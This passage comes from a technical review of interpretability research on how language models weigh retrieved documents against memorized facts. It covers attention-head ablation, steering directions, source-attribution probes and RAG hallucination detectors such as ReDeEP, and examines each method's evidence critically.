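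They switched off whole layers, then only the attention or feed-forward part of each layer. With no false claim, removing almost any part made the remembered answer less probable. With a one-sentence false claim, some removals lowered its probability and others raised it. With a paragraph, removing almost any part raised it. If a component always favored the context, switching it off should have raised the remembered answer's probability in every conflict. Removal had this effect in all three conditions for only six of the 26 attention parts, one of the 26 feed-forward parts, and no whole layer.

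They then took the four heads that had raised the probability of the planted answer the most when switched off in the one-sentence test, and so looked most like memory heads. The table shows how the probability of each answer changed when they switched off each head. "Head 8,0" means head 0 in layer 8.

| Answer and form of the claim | Head 8,0 | Head 15,6 | Head 9,3 | Head 13,5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
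| Planted answer, one sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Planted answer, paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Remembered answer, one sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Remembered answer, paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Heads 9,3 and 13,5 supported the model's memory when the competing claim was a single sentence, and the context when the claim came in a paragraph. Li, Chen and Tong call this *superposition*, meaning that one head carries information from both memory and context, and its role depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

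Their theoretical model shows how ordinary training could produce such a head. They analyzed a transformer with two layers and one head in each, which has to learn two tasks. In one, it recalls the answer that belongs to a subject. In the other, it finds an earlier occurrence of a trigger word and copies the word that followed it. Both tasks end with the same trigger word, so at that point the second layer's head may attend to the subject, to the word it could copy, or to both. When a prompt contains both, the model gives the remembered answer if

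$$e^{C_2}C_4 > e^{C_1}C_3$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the fact about the subject. All four numbers belong to the same head, so labeling it a memory head or a context head would be wrong. Switching off the first layer's head makes the second layer's head switch from copying to recall. This toy model explains how a head can change roles without any change to its weights, but it doesn't prove that large models work the same way.

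Switching off an attention head may have the opposite effect when other heads are switched off too, because switching off an early head changes the input to later ones. Li, Chen and Tong looked for heads that, when switched off alone, made the remembered answer more probable even when the prompt included a convincing paragraph that contradicted it. The probability of the remembered answer was 0.03 in the unedited model, 0.12 with the best head switched off, and 0.24 with the best three. With the best ten it fell to 0.14, although switching off each of the ten alone had raised it.

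Their own method, JuICE, uses only heads whose effect has the same direction in every kind of conflict. It runs the model once and saves the outputs of those heads, then runs it a second time and adds scaled copies of the saved outputs. Because the copies come from the unedited run, an early edit can't distort them. The table compares average accuracy on six kinds of fact in one of the models they tested, where the correct reply is always the remembered answer:

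| Method | No false claim | One-sentence claim | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Switching off heads, as Jin and colleagues did | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Switching heads off lowered the model's score by 17 points on questions with no false claim. Jin and colleagues had warned that the heads they removed might have other functions, and this drop suggests they were right.

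The case for fixed roles rests mostly on small, older models and on one-sentence claims, so the evidence now favors roles that change with the input. Li, Chen and Tong's table of switching heads covers only four heads in one small model, but the drop from 0.24 to 0.14 also supports changing roles, as does the weaker specialization in Llama 3.1. Measurements of "context heads" could still help to detect answers from memory, but heads picked using one-sentence falsehoods may not play the same role when the model reads a full page.

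### A direction that turns context-following up or down

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the point at which the model selects between the two answers, rather than for the heads that supply each one. They gave the model a false statement, a question and an instruction, such as "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context". For "The capital of France is London", the correct reply is "London" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second. They counted a question as correct only if the model got both replies right, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task until it did so for about 95 percent of questions.

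Minder and colleagues ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the outputs of some attention layers at the last position from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer in both directions. But the answer "London" had a low probability until after layer 24, so the middle layers could not have been passing on the answer itself. They concluded that these layers encode which source to follow, and that later layers use this to retrieve the matching answer.

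They next asked whether a single number might hold the choice. A residual-stream vector has thousands of entries, but a *direction* in that space, a unit vector *u*, picks out one number from it, the projection $u^{\top}h$. They trained *u* at layer 16 so that copying this one number between the paired runs flipped the answer. To steer the model, they then removed the instruction and set the number by hand:

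$$h' = h-(u^{\top}h)\,u+c\,u$$

Steering with *c* = 6 should make the model follow the context, and steering with *c* = −6 should make it follow its memory. Steering alone produced the correct answer in both cases for 83 percent of questions. The same direction did so for 73 percent of questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned for the task. It failed completely in the base version unless the prompt included worked examples. The researchers found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

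Even without steering, the model's value along this direction differed between the two instructions, and models with a larger difference did better on the task (correlation 0.908). But the prompts in these experiments stated which source to use. A RAG system gives the same instruction with every question, and it remains unclear why the model then follows a document in one case and not in another. Steering also worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context than when the context only changed one step of a calculation.

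### Does the unedited model use such a direction?

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (September 2026) tested whether a direction that can steer a model also explains what the model does without intervention. Pushing a model hard along some direction may change its answer even if the model hardly relies on that direction otherwise.

In one experiment, a false claim stayed the same and only its stated authority changed. One prompt includes the statement "The grass is definitely purple", another describes the same claim as an unverified rumor, and both then ask the model to choose the color of grass from 12 options. Other versions varied the credibility of the source, the evidence cited, the number of people who agreed or the speaker's stated certainty. All of these changes made the models more likely to follow the claim, except the change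 in certainty. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" altered the behavior of Qwen2.5-7B by only about one percentage point.

To find a direction for authority, they used prompts in which the claim was true, so that context and memory agreed. At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for high-authority and low-authority prompts as the direction *s*. They then used *s* to steer Qwen2.5-7B on prompts with false claims. Adding a large multiple of *s* to the activations for low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 14 to 76 percent. Subtracting it from the activations for high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90 to 6 percent.

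The exchange of natural values is a stricter test. For each pair of prompts with the same false claim, they measured the activation along *s*, which is $z=s^{\top}h$. They then gave the low-authority prompt the value from its high-authority twin, and left the rest of the vector alone:

$$h'_L=h_L+(z_H-z_L)\,s$$

They also made the reverse exchange. No activation received a larger push along *s* than the difference between two real prompts. Because an exchange at one layer had little effect, they repeated it at eight layers in a single run. Their summary measure is

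$$\text{gap closure}=\frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H}-p_L)+(p_H-p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H-p_L}$$

where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the shares of prompts on which the model follows the false claim, and the arrows mark prompts with exchanged values. Gap closure was 68 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 30 percent in OLMo-2-7B. Random directions had almost no effect.

These figures make the effect sound larger than it is, because the numerator adds the changes from both exchanges. If exchanging the values made each prompt behave exactly like its twin, gap closure would be 200 percent, not 100. Suppose a model follows the claim in 90 of 100 high-authority prompts and in 10 of 100 low-authority ones. A gap closure of 68 percent could mean that the exchanges moved these counts to 63 and 37, about a third of the way in each direction. The paper also reports the halved figure, about 0.35 for Qwen,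 but its abstract describes the exchange as reproducing "30–68%" of the shift.

Comparison with matched controls, which exchange values along other directions typical of the model's activations, also gives stronger evidence for Qwen than for the other models. In Qwen, the effect was about seven times that of the best control, compared with 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo.

Shih and colleagues also tried exchanging two, three or four numbers per layer instead of one. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the halved measure from 0.33 to 0.84 on questions kept out of the search. But directions built from shuffled authority labels often worked just as well. For the two-number version, all 99 shuffled sets matched or beat the real one. Exchanging more of the activation changes the answer more, but this result doesn't show that the extra numbers have anything to do with authority.

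### A direction from another task

A useful signal would have to mean the same thing for different kinds of question. Shih and colleagues built a second task for Qwen2.5-7B that asks what objects are made of. When they exchanged values from material prompts along a direction learned on materials, gap closure was 57 percent. When they exchanged the same values along the direction learned on colors, it was 9 percent, barely above the best control's 4 percent. The reverse test on colors gave a similar result, with 74 percent for the color direction and 21 percent for the material direction.

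They then kept the direction from the material task and inserted values from color prompts along it. Gap closure was 68 percent, and it fell to 8 percent when they broke the link between the values and their authority labels. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts. So little more than "high" or "low" seems to carry over between tasks, while the direction in which the model represents it differs from task to task. All of these percentages use a scale on which 200 means a complete reversal.

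The last experiment used facts about US states and about countries, again in Qwen2.5-7B. The authority direction from one domain separated high-authority from low-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the chance that a random high-authority prompt scores above a random low-authority one) between 0.995 and 1.000. But exchanging values along that direction barely changed the answers. The largest effect at any of the 28 layers was 0.014 for one transfer and 0.038 for the other, while authority shifted the model's choices by 0.454 and 0.492 in the unedited runs.

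The experiment exchanged only one layer at a time, and single-layer exchanges had little effect in the color task too. It therefore doesn't rule out that the direction matters over several layers, which the researchers didn't test for states and countries.

A control from the same experiment is better evidence. It added redundant sentences to the prompts, saying that each place was itself and instructing the model to output each candidate answer unchanged. The influence of authority on the model's choices fell from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states, but the authority signal kept at least 90 percent of its strength and remained almost as easy to read. Irrelevant padding weakened the influence of authority in a similar way.

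A detector of answers from memory can use a signal that doesn't cause the model's choice, as long as the signal always accompanies that choice. In the color task, the reading along the authority direction did separate answers that followed the claim from answers that followed memory. For states and countries, however, adding a few redundant sentences removed most of the connection between stated authority and the model's choice. The readings would have stayed nearly the same, so a detector that treated a high reading as a sign that the model had followed its document would have been wrong more often. Retrieved documents also contain redundant text, so a probe that scores almost perfectly on one set of prompts still needs to be checked against the model's actual choices on prompts with different wording and padding.

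## Can a classifier read the source from the model's activations?

Training a probe to read the source of an answer takes four steps:

1. Choose a position in the text, such as the last token of the question or the first token of the reply, and save the residual-stream vector that the model computes there at some layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Give each vector a label: 1 if the answer came from memory, 0 if it came from the context.
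3. Fit a *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability of "memory".
4. Test the fitted probe on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The model computes its activations anyway, so running a trained probe on them adds almost no computation to an answer, and fitting one took Brink and colleagues less than a minute. Getting labels for the training examples is harder. Some researchers use cases where the documents contradict the model's memory, because the reply then shows which source the model used. Others build inputs in which the model has only one source to draw on.

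### Labels from conflicts

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that each stated a falsehood contradicting a fact the model had stored, then asked about that fact. They labeled a reply "context" if it matched the falsehood and "memory" if it matched the stored fact, and discarded all other replies. They then trained separate probes for different tokens and layers in four models.

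The best probe classified 87 percent of replies correctly. It used layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, where Yu and colleagues had found a head that promoted memorized capitals, though that may be a coincidence. As a control, the researchers trained probes on the first token of the prompt, whose vector contains no information about later words because the model processes text from left to right. These probes were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Using a different random sample of examples could change the method's accuracy by up to 11 points.

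The control shows that the fitting procedure doesn't create the signal, but it doesn't show what the signal is. Models are more likely to keep a remembered fact when its subject is well known. A probe could therefore score above chance by detecting how familiar the subject is, even if the vector didn't encode which source the model was about to use.

### Detecting a conflict and detecting the source

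Some probes that seem to identify the source of an answer actually detect that the context contradicts the model's memory. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses one probe to detect the conflict and another to predict the source. Both probes read the activations at the last position of the prompt in Llama3-8B, before the model has written anything.

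The conflict probe predicted whether a passage contradicted the model's closed-book answer or agreed with it. It was no better than guessing in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8 and reached about 90 percent accuracy at layer 14. The source probe used only contradicting passages and predicted whether the reply would match the passage or the model's memory. It kept improving until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source.

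A gap of two layers is weak evidence for that order of events. The main results also come from NQSwap, a set of passages made by replacing names as Longpre and colleagues did, so the conflict probe may partly have detected edited text, which may be easier than detecting a conflict.

Zhao and colleagues also found a difference that can be measured without a trained classifier. Between layers 20 and 30, the vectors were more skewed when the model followed the passage, meaning a small share of their entries held more of the total. This is a difference between groups of answers, so it doesn't by itself show how well one vector's skew would identify the source of one answer.

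A conflict probe gives the same output whether the model adopts a false statement or resists it. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on Meta's Llama 2 models to distinguish passages that support a well-known fact from passages that contradict it. ChatGPT wrote 100 passages of each kind for each of 50 facts. After reading a contradicting passage, the 7-billion-weight base model still gave the true answer 32 percent of the time. Even if a probe recognized every contradicting passage, using its output to identify the source would give the wrong result for about a third of those answers. The error would be smaller for the chat versions, which the researchers used for most of the probing, because they kept the true answer only 5 to 15 percent of the time.

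### Conflicts in computer code

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) extended this work to programming. They asked three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, to solve problems in Python and noted which functions each solution used. They then told the model that Python had removed one of those functions and gave it the same problem again. If the new program still called the function, they counted it as an answer from memory. Even the largest model called the removed function in 83 percent of its new programs.

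They describe their probe as a test of whether a response relies on memory or on the prompt. But their appendix lists the data as "conflict" and "true" statements, which are labels for prompts rather than responses. The accuracy figures also suggest that the probe learned to classify prompts. About 67 percent of the statements in their question-answering data were conflicts. At the earliest layer, the probes for all three models scored 66 to 67 percent, which is what a probe would score by labeling every statement a conflict.

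Labels based on the source would have differed widely between the models. When a bare statement named a false capital, the smallest model repeated that capital 48 percent of the time and the largest less than 1 percent. The probe's accuracy of up to 99 percent in the later layers therefore probably measures how well it told false statements from true ones.

Bae and colleagues then trained the probe on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested it on code, where half the examples were conflicts. In more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's layers, accuracy was exactly 50 percent, as if the probe had given every prompt the same label. Accuracy reached 80.65 percent at layer 20, the figure in the paper's abstract, but fell back to 50 percent two layers later. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe at layer 23 was right 28 percent of the time, so it mostly had the two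 classes reversed.

Without labeled code examples, a developer couldn't have known to use layer 20. Bae and colleagues conclude that the models don't strongly represent conflict as a general, linearly readable concept, though they see signs of such a concept in the largest. Shih and colleagues found something similar for stated authority, whose direction in the model also differed between tasks.

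### Labels without conflicts

Brink and colleagues avoided conflicts by giving the model only one source in each example. Their method, AttriWiki, deletes a name from a Wikipedia passage if the model knows it and leaves it in otherwise. For example, a passage about *Frankenstein* might end with the unfinished sentence "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". A model that knows the answer has to recall Mary Shelley's name because it has been deleted, and a model that doesn't has to read it in the passage. When the name stays in, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which edits the passages, deletes a different name so that a classifier can't identify the memory examples by their deletions.

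How each example is constructed determines its label. The method produced between 24,336 and 27,244 examples for each of three models, and no Wikipedia article supplied both training and test examples.

The simplest probe, the logistic regression on the last layer, scored between 0.84 and 0.90. The improved version blends all the layers:

$$\bar h=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha_\ell h_\ell,\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{softmax}(\theta),\qquad p=\sigma(w^{\top}\bar h+b)$$

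Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer ℓ, and $\alpha_\ell$ is that layer's share of the blend. The softmax makes the shares positive and makes them sum to 1. Training sets θ together with the weights *w* and the constant *b*, so the probe learns which layers to use as well as what to look for in them. Nearly all of the blend came from layers 10 to 24. At the first token of the reply, layer 16 had the largest share in Llama-3.1-8B, and this is the same layer at which Minder and colleagues could steer that model toward one source or the other.

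The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the two classes. A perfect probe scores 1. On evenly split classes, random guessing scores about 0.5, and a probe that always gives the same label scores about 0.33. The table shows the layer-weighted probe's scores on AttriWiki passages kept out of training, then on conflicts like those of Tighidet and colleagues. The last column shows the earlier type of probe's scores on the same conflicts.

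| Model | AttriWiki, first token of the reply | AttriWiki, last token of the name | Conflicts, AttriWiki probe | Conflicts, earlier probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes scored best at the last token of the name, but a probe there works only after the model has written the whole name, and only if software can locate a name in the reply. Brink and colleagues therefore ran most of their further tests at the first token of the reply. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network raised the scores by only about one point.

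### What else could the probe be reading?

The first possible explanation for the high scores is the wording of the passages. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers on the text alone, and these scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Phrases such as "born in" and "towns" were more common in passages with names the model had to read, while broader terms such as "countries" were more common in passages with names it could recall. Wording therefore predicts the source to some extent, but not well enough to explain scores above 0.9.

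The probe might instead detect whether the model knows the name, since every memory example in the training data has a known name and every context example has an unknown one. To test this, Brink and colleagues used questions that the model could answer from memory but whose passage also contained the answer. The probe classified 87.1 percent of these as context, which it wouldn't have done if it only recognized known names. This figure isn't an accuracy, because nobody knows which source the model used in those cases.

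A third possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that the classifier may be detecting whether the passage contains the answer. In AttriWiki, the passage contains the answer in every context example and in no memory example. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing Before Answering* that a model's activations can carry this information. They replaced the names in 2,391 questions and their documents so that the model could not rely on memory. Each input then held five documents that together contained one answer, no answer or two contradictory answers.

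A logistic regression on one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt told these three situations apart with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models with up to 32 billion weights. Two classifiers given only the text scored 0.36 and 0.37, where guessing would give 0.33. Most of the models did poorly when a prompt asked them to refuse or to report a conflict, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did as well with the best prompt as with the regression (0.82).

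Huq and colleagues' labels describe the documents, regardless of how the model uses them. A probe trained on AttriWiki's labels could score highly by learning much the same information about the documents. At the first token of the reply, it could also learn the simpler distinction of whether the word the model has just written already appeared in the input.

In one control, Brink and colleagues tested this directly by placing the correct answer, word for word, in a passage unrelated to the question. A match between answer and passage then no longer indicated the source. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell to 0.724 for the layer-weighted linear probe and to 0.541, close to guessing, for the small neural network. The network had evidently learned to detect repeated words. The linear probe relied on them less, but it still made far more mistakes than on ordinary questions.

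Some of those mistakes may not be mistakes. A passage that mentions "Mary Shelley" in another connection could still help a model come up with her name, which would make "context" partly right. Brink and colleagues also didn't check that every passage in this test was irrelevant.

### Does the probe transfer to other questions?

Brink and colleagues report that their probe, without retraining, was 92 to almost 100 percent accurate on two outside question sets. In the first, SQuAD, each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. They kept only the questions that the model couldn't answer without the paragraph, so the correct label was always "context". The second, WebQuestions, has no paragraphs, so the correct label was always "memory".

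A rule that labels an answer "context" whenever the input contains a paragraph would score 100 percent on both collections. The probe's high scores are therefore weak evidence that it can read the source of an answer, because it could score about as high by detecting only whether a paragraph is present.

The control with irrelevant passages partly answers this objection. Brink and colleagues took SQuAD questions that the model could answer from memory and paired each with a randomly chosen paragraph. The probe labeled 92 percent of the answers "memory", whereas the simple rule would have labeled all of them "context". So the probe doesn't just detect whether a paragraph is present.

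The control can't show whether the probe detects the source of an answer or just the presence of its words in the input, because a random paragraph rarely contains the answer. A program that searched the input for the words of the reply would give the expected label in almost every test so far. It would find the answer in the SQuAD paragraphs, but not in the random paragraphs or in WebQuestions. It would also work on the conflict questions, because a reply that follows the planted falsehood repeats a name from the prompt, while a remembered answer usually doesn't. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on those questions, so it can't be reacting only to the document. The planted falsehood is always present, so a detector that did that would score about 0.33. The probe could still be comparing the reply with the document.

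The probe did worst on the test that put the answer in an unrelated passage, which is the only test where a word search should give a different label from the answer's actual source. If the probe mostly detects repeated words, an operator could get much of the same information by searching the documents for the answer. The probe would be more useful for paraphrased answers, which a word search misses, but it was tested mostly on names.

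The labels in the irrelevant-passage control are also uncertain. Jeripity Venkata, whose summaries of earlier work contain errors, reports that Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that models dropped the answer they had learned in training in over 60 percent of cases when given a passage, even an irrelevant one. If that holds for these models, some of the 8 percent of answers that the probe labeled "context" may have come from the irrelevant passage.

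Brink and colleagues' analysis of errors fits that reading. They report that errors rise by up to 70 percent when an answer comes from the wrong source. That figure comes from questions with an irrelevant passage, where the probe had labeled the answer "context". When the model needed the passage, answers labeled "memory" were about 30 percent more likely to be wrong. Labels unrelated to the model's behavior wouldn't produce this pattern, but searching the passage for the answer's words might, because an answer copied from an irrelevant passage is usually wrong, and so is an answer that doesn't appear in a relevant one.

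None of these tests covers questions that neither the model nor the passage can answer. An operator would want to know that the reply to such a question is a guess, but the probe can only label it "memory" or "context", and its training data contained no such examples.

### Which labels are better?

Brink and colleagues argue that labels from conflicts reflect both which source the model used and how it resolved a contradiction. A probe trained on conflicts might learn signs that a persuasive document has overridden the model's memory, and these signs may be absent in ordinary use, where conflicts seem to be rare. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without conflicts is preferable, because their probe did better on conflicts than the earlier probe even though its training data contained none.

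However, the two probes differed in more than their labels. The earlier probe used a single layer at the last token of the prompt, while the AttriWiki probe used all the layers at the first token of the reply. By then, a model asked about Poland has already begun to write "Warsaw" or "London", so the later position makes the task easier. The 13-point gain in Llama-3.1-8B can't be credited to the labels until someone trains the same layer-weighted probe at the same position on both kinds of data.

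Labels from conflicts also have an advantage over AttriWiki's because they record what the model did. Every prompt contains the planted fact and every model has memorized the stored one, so a probe can't succeed by detecting whether a document or a memory is available. AttriWiki's labels record which source was available, and the researchers infer that the model used it. That inference is safe for AttriWiki's own examples, since the model had nowhere else to find the name, but a probe trained on them may have learned to detect availability rather than use.

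A training set could combine the strengths of both by including irrelevant passages that mention the answer, conflicts in which the model sometimes follows its memory, and passages missing one name. As a step in this direction, Brink and colleagues suggest removing the examples that a text-only classifier gets right and training on the rest.

### Where these probes stop working

The AttriWiki probe's performance depends heavily on the subject of the question. On the conflict questions, it scored between 0.76 and 0.84 for geography, which made up 70 to 89 percent of the questions, depending on the model. For questions about companies and their products, it scored 0.37 in Mistral-7B, 0.54 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the earlier probe scored 0.76. Brink and colleagues attribute the low scores to their training data, which contained almost no facts about product ownership. An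 airline's chatbot mostly answers questions about the airline's own products, so a probe trained on Wikipedia might do worst on those questions.

Every model also needs its own probe, because a probe trained on one model's activations doesn't work on another's. Preparing the data for a new model took up to ten hours on one graphics processor and, for Qwen2.5-7B, $2.33 in fees for GPT-4o mini. That isn't much, but a developer who retrains the model may have to repeat the work. Brink and colleagues also didn't test whether their probe keeps working when the prompt contains redundant sentences. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, such sentences left an internal signal readable but broke most of its link to the model's choices.

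The method is designed for short factual answers. Brink and colleagues say that it struggles with replies without a clear name, and they suggest combining the scores of many tokens instead of using one. A long reply that mixes the two sources would need a label for each claim. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that classifies every token while a model reasons about images and text. It distinguishes a conflict that exists in the input from one that affects the token being written. Tokens affected by a conflict are so rare that training has to give them extra weight, or the probe would learn to always predict "no conflict". Its labels, too, are for conflicts, so it wouldn't flag a remembered claim that agreed with the text.

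These studies test source probes only on models with at most 8 billion weights. Huq and colleagues' probes worked on models with up to 32 billion, but those probes classify the state of the documents, not the source of the answer. Outside researchers usually can't test probes on the largest commercial models, because the companies sell access to a model's output text but don't share its activations. An operator who rents a closed model would need the developer to train the probe.

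## Can scores of context use and memory use detect unsupported answers?

Labeling whether the documents support an answer is easier than labeling which source produced it, because a person can compare the answer with the documents. For the RAGTruth collection, people checked nearly 18,000 replies this way and marked the passages that the supplied documents contradict or don't support. Several research groups have used such labels to test detectors that compute a context score, for how much the model used its documents, and a memory score, for how much it used its memory. These detectors flag a reply when the memory score is high and the context score is low.

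### A context score and a memory score

The approach began with *ReDeEP*, which starts from the idea that attention heads copy from the context while feed-forward layers add remembered facts. Its context score works on one written token and one attention head at a time:

1. Rank the tokens of the documents by how strongly the head attends to them from the position of the written token.
2. Keep the top 10 percent and average their last-layer vectors. Call the average *e*.
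3. Compute the cosine similarity between *e* and the last-layer vector of the written token.

$$E_n^{\ell,k}=\frac{e\cdot x_n^{L}}{\|e\|\,\|x_n^{L}\|}$$

Here $x_n^{L}$ is the last-layer vector of token *n*, and *k* is a head in layer ℓ. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

The memory score measures how much one feed-forward layer changes the prediction. It applies the logit lens just before the layer and just after it, and compares the two sets of probabilities:

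$$P_n^{\ell}=\mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\mathrm{mid},\ell})\,\|\,q(x_n^{\ell})\big)$$

where *q* turns a vector into probabilities for the next token, and "mid" marks the vector between the attention part and the feed-forward part of layer ℓ. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares two distributions *p* and *r* through their average *m*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,r)=\tfrac12\sum_v p_v\ln\frac{p_v}{m_v}+\tfrac12\sum_v r_v\ln\frac{r_v}{m_v}$$

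It is 0 if the distributions are the same and at most ln 2, about 0.69.

A regression then combines the scores for a chosen set *F* of feed-forward layers and a chosen set *A* of copying heads:

$$H(t)=\alpha\sum_{\ell\in F}P_t^{\ell}-\beta\sum_{(\ell,k)\in A}E_t^{\ell,k}$$

A reply's score is the average of its tokens' scores. This example uses the altered passage about Taiwan, one layer, one head, α = 1, β = 0.2 and invented numbers. Before the layer, the lens gives "Taiwan" 0.8 and "Germany" 0.2. The layer swaps these values and the model writes "Germany", so the memory score is 0.193. If *e* is (3, 4) and the vector for "Germany" is (4, −3), the context score is 0 and the total is 0.193. In another run, the layer only lowers "Taiwan" from 0.8 to 0.75, and the model writes "Taiwan", whose vector is (4, 3). The memory score is then 0.002 and the context score is 0.96, for a total of 0.002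 − 0.2 × 0.96 = −0.190.

Averaging over tokens can hide a short error. If nine tokens of a reply score −0.190 and one scores 0.193, the reply scores −0.152, close to the score of a reply with no error.

A second version of ReDeEP splits the documents and the reply into chunks. For each reply chunk, it finds the document chunk that an attention head attends to most, then uses a separate embedding model to score how similar the two texts are. The model's attention only selects the document chunk, so scoring the reply this way is close to checking whether that chunk supports it.

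### What ReDeEP found

The researchers first checked the scores on Llama-2-7B's replies in RAGTruth. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was higher for truthful replies than for replies with a RAG hallucination. The memory scores of the later feed-forward layers were higher for replies with a hallucination. These results compare group averages and don't test the scores on single replies.

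Two experiments tested for a causal effect. One replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers, and the other multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Each change lowered the probability of truthful replies more than the same change to neighboring heads or layers did. These heads and layers therefore matter for truthful replies, but multiplying a layer's output by ten could disrupt a model in many ways unrelated to memory.

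For replies with a hallucination, the researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether the text that the attention heads favored was enough to expose the error. It was in 77.5 percent of cases. The model had mostly attended to the right text and still written something the documents didn't support. This doesn't fit the idea that unsupported answers come from a model ignoring its documents.

The table gives the AUROC of the better of the two versions on RAGTruth, next to the strongest rival in the same comparison.

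| Model | ReDeEP | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 (RAGAS) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 (SEP) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 (SAPLMA) |

RAGAS uses another model, here GPT-4o mini, to split a reply into short claims and check each against the documents. SEP probes the model's activations for uncertainty about the meaning of the answer, and SAPLMA probes them for signs of a false statement. ReDeEP's lead on RAGTruth was 0.015 to 0.043. Its lead was larger for two of the models on Dolly, a smaller collection of summaries, question answering and information extraction. These included Llama-2-13B, for which ReDeEP scored 0.842 against 0.721.

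Most of this performance came from the context score. In the version that works on single tokens, the context score alone reached 0.723, 0.804 and 0.734 on RAGTruth, and the memory score added only 0.009 to 0.019. The memory score added more in the version that works on chunks, up to 0.10 for Llama-2-13B.

### A rule that looks only at the task

RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news, and turning structured data into text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports ReDeEP's AUROC for each task separately.

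| Model | Questions | Data to text | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.597 | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

In every row, the combined figure is higher than the figure for any single task. This can happen because hallucination rates differ between tasks. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 percent of its data-to-text replies, 52 percent of its answers to questions and 46 percent of its summaries. A detector that gives all data-to-text replies a high score will therefore rank many replies with hallucinations above replies without them, even if it can't tell the two apart within a task.

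Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that uses only the task type, predicting a hallucination if the task is data to text and none otherwise. It reached an AUROC of 0.712 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON data, and a simple probe on the model's last layer recognized such prompts perfectly. ReDeEP's scores could therefore have differed between tasks because the inputs look different.

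ReDeEP sets the number of heads, the number of layers and the weights separately for each model and collection. On RAGTruth, the token version used one head and ten feed-forward layers for Llama-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 layers for Llama-3-8B. If 30 of 32 layers count as adding memory, the selection does little to show where a model keeps its facts. Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether the settings carry over to another collection. When they used the RAGTruth settings for Llama-3-8B on Dolly, the AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing, compared with 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly.

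Simple probes did no better on new data. A logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations beat ReDeEP on each of the three tasks, scoring 0.64 to 0.69, but fell to 0.51 on questions from SQuAD. A score that falls to chance on a new collection can't be a general measure of whether a model used its documents.

*FACTUM* (2026), a paper on detecting false citations, makes two further criticisms. The first is that ReDeEP's context score covers the whole prompt, including instructions and the user's question, though the published formula ranks only the documents' tokens. The second is that the logit lens is an unreliable guide to what the middle layers contain, which affects every memory score that relies on it.

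### Swapping the documents

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) designed *LUMINA* to detect hallucinations without choosing particular heads and layers. They also pointed out that ReDeEP's evidence links its scores to hallucinations but does not show that the scores measure the use of context or memory.

LUMINA's context score runs the model a second time on the same question and the same partial reply, but with documents that belong to a different question. If the next-token probabilities change a lot, the model was relying on the real documents. Yeh and colleagues measure the change with a statistic called *maximum mean discrepancy*. With the cosine version that they use, it can be rearranged to

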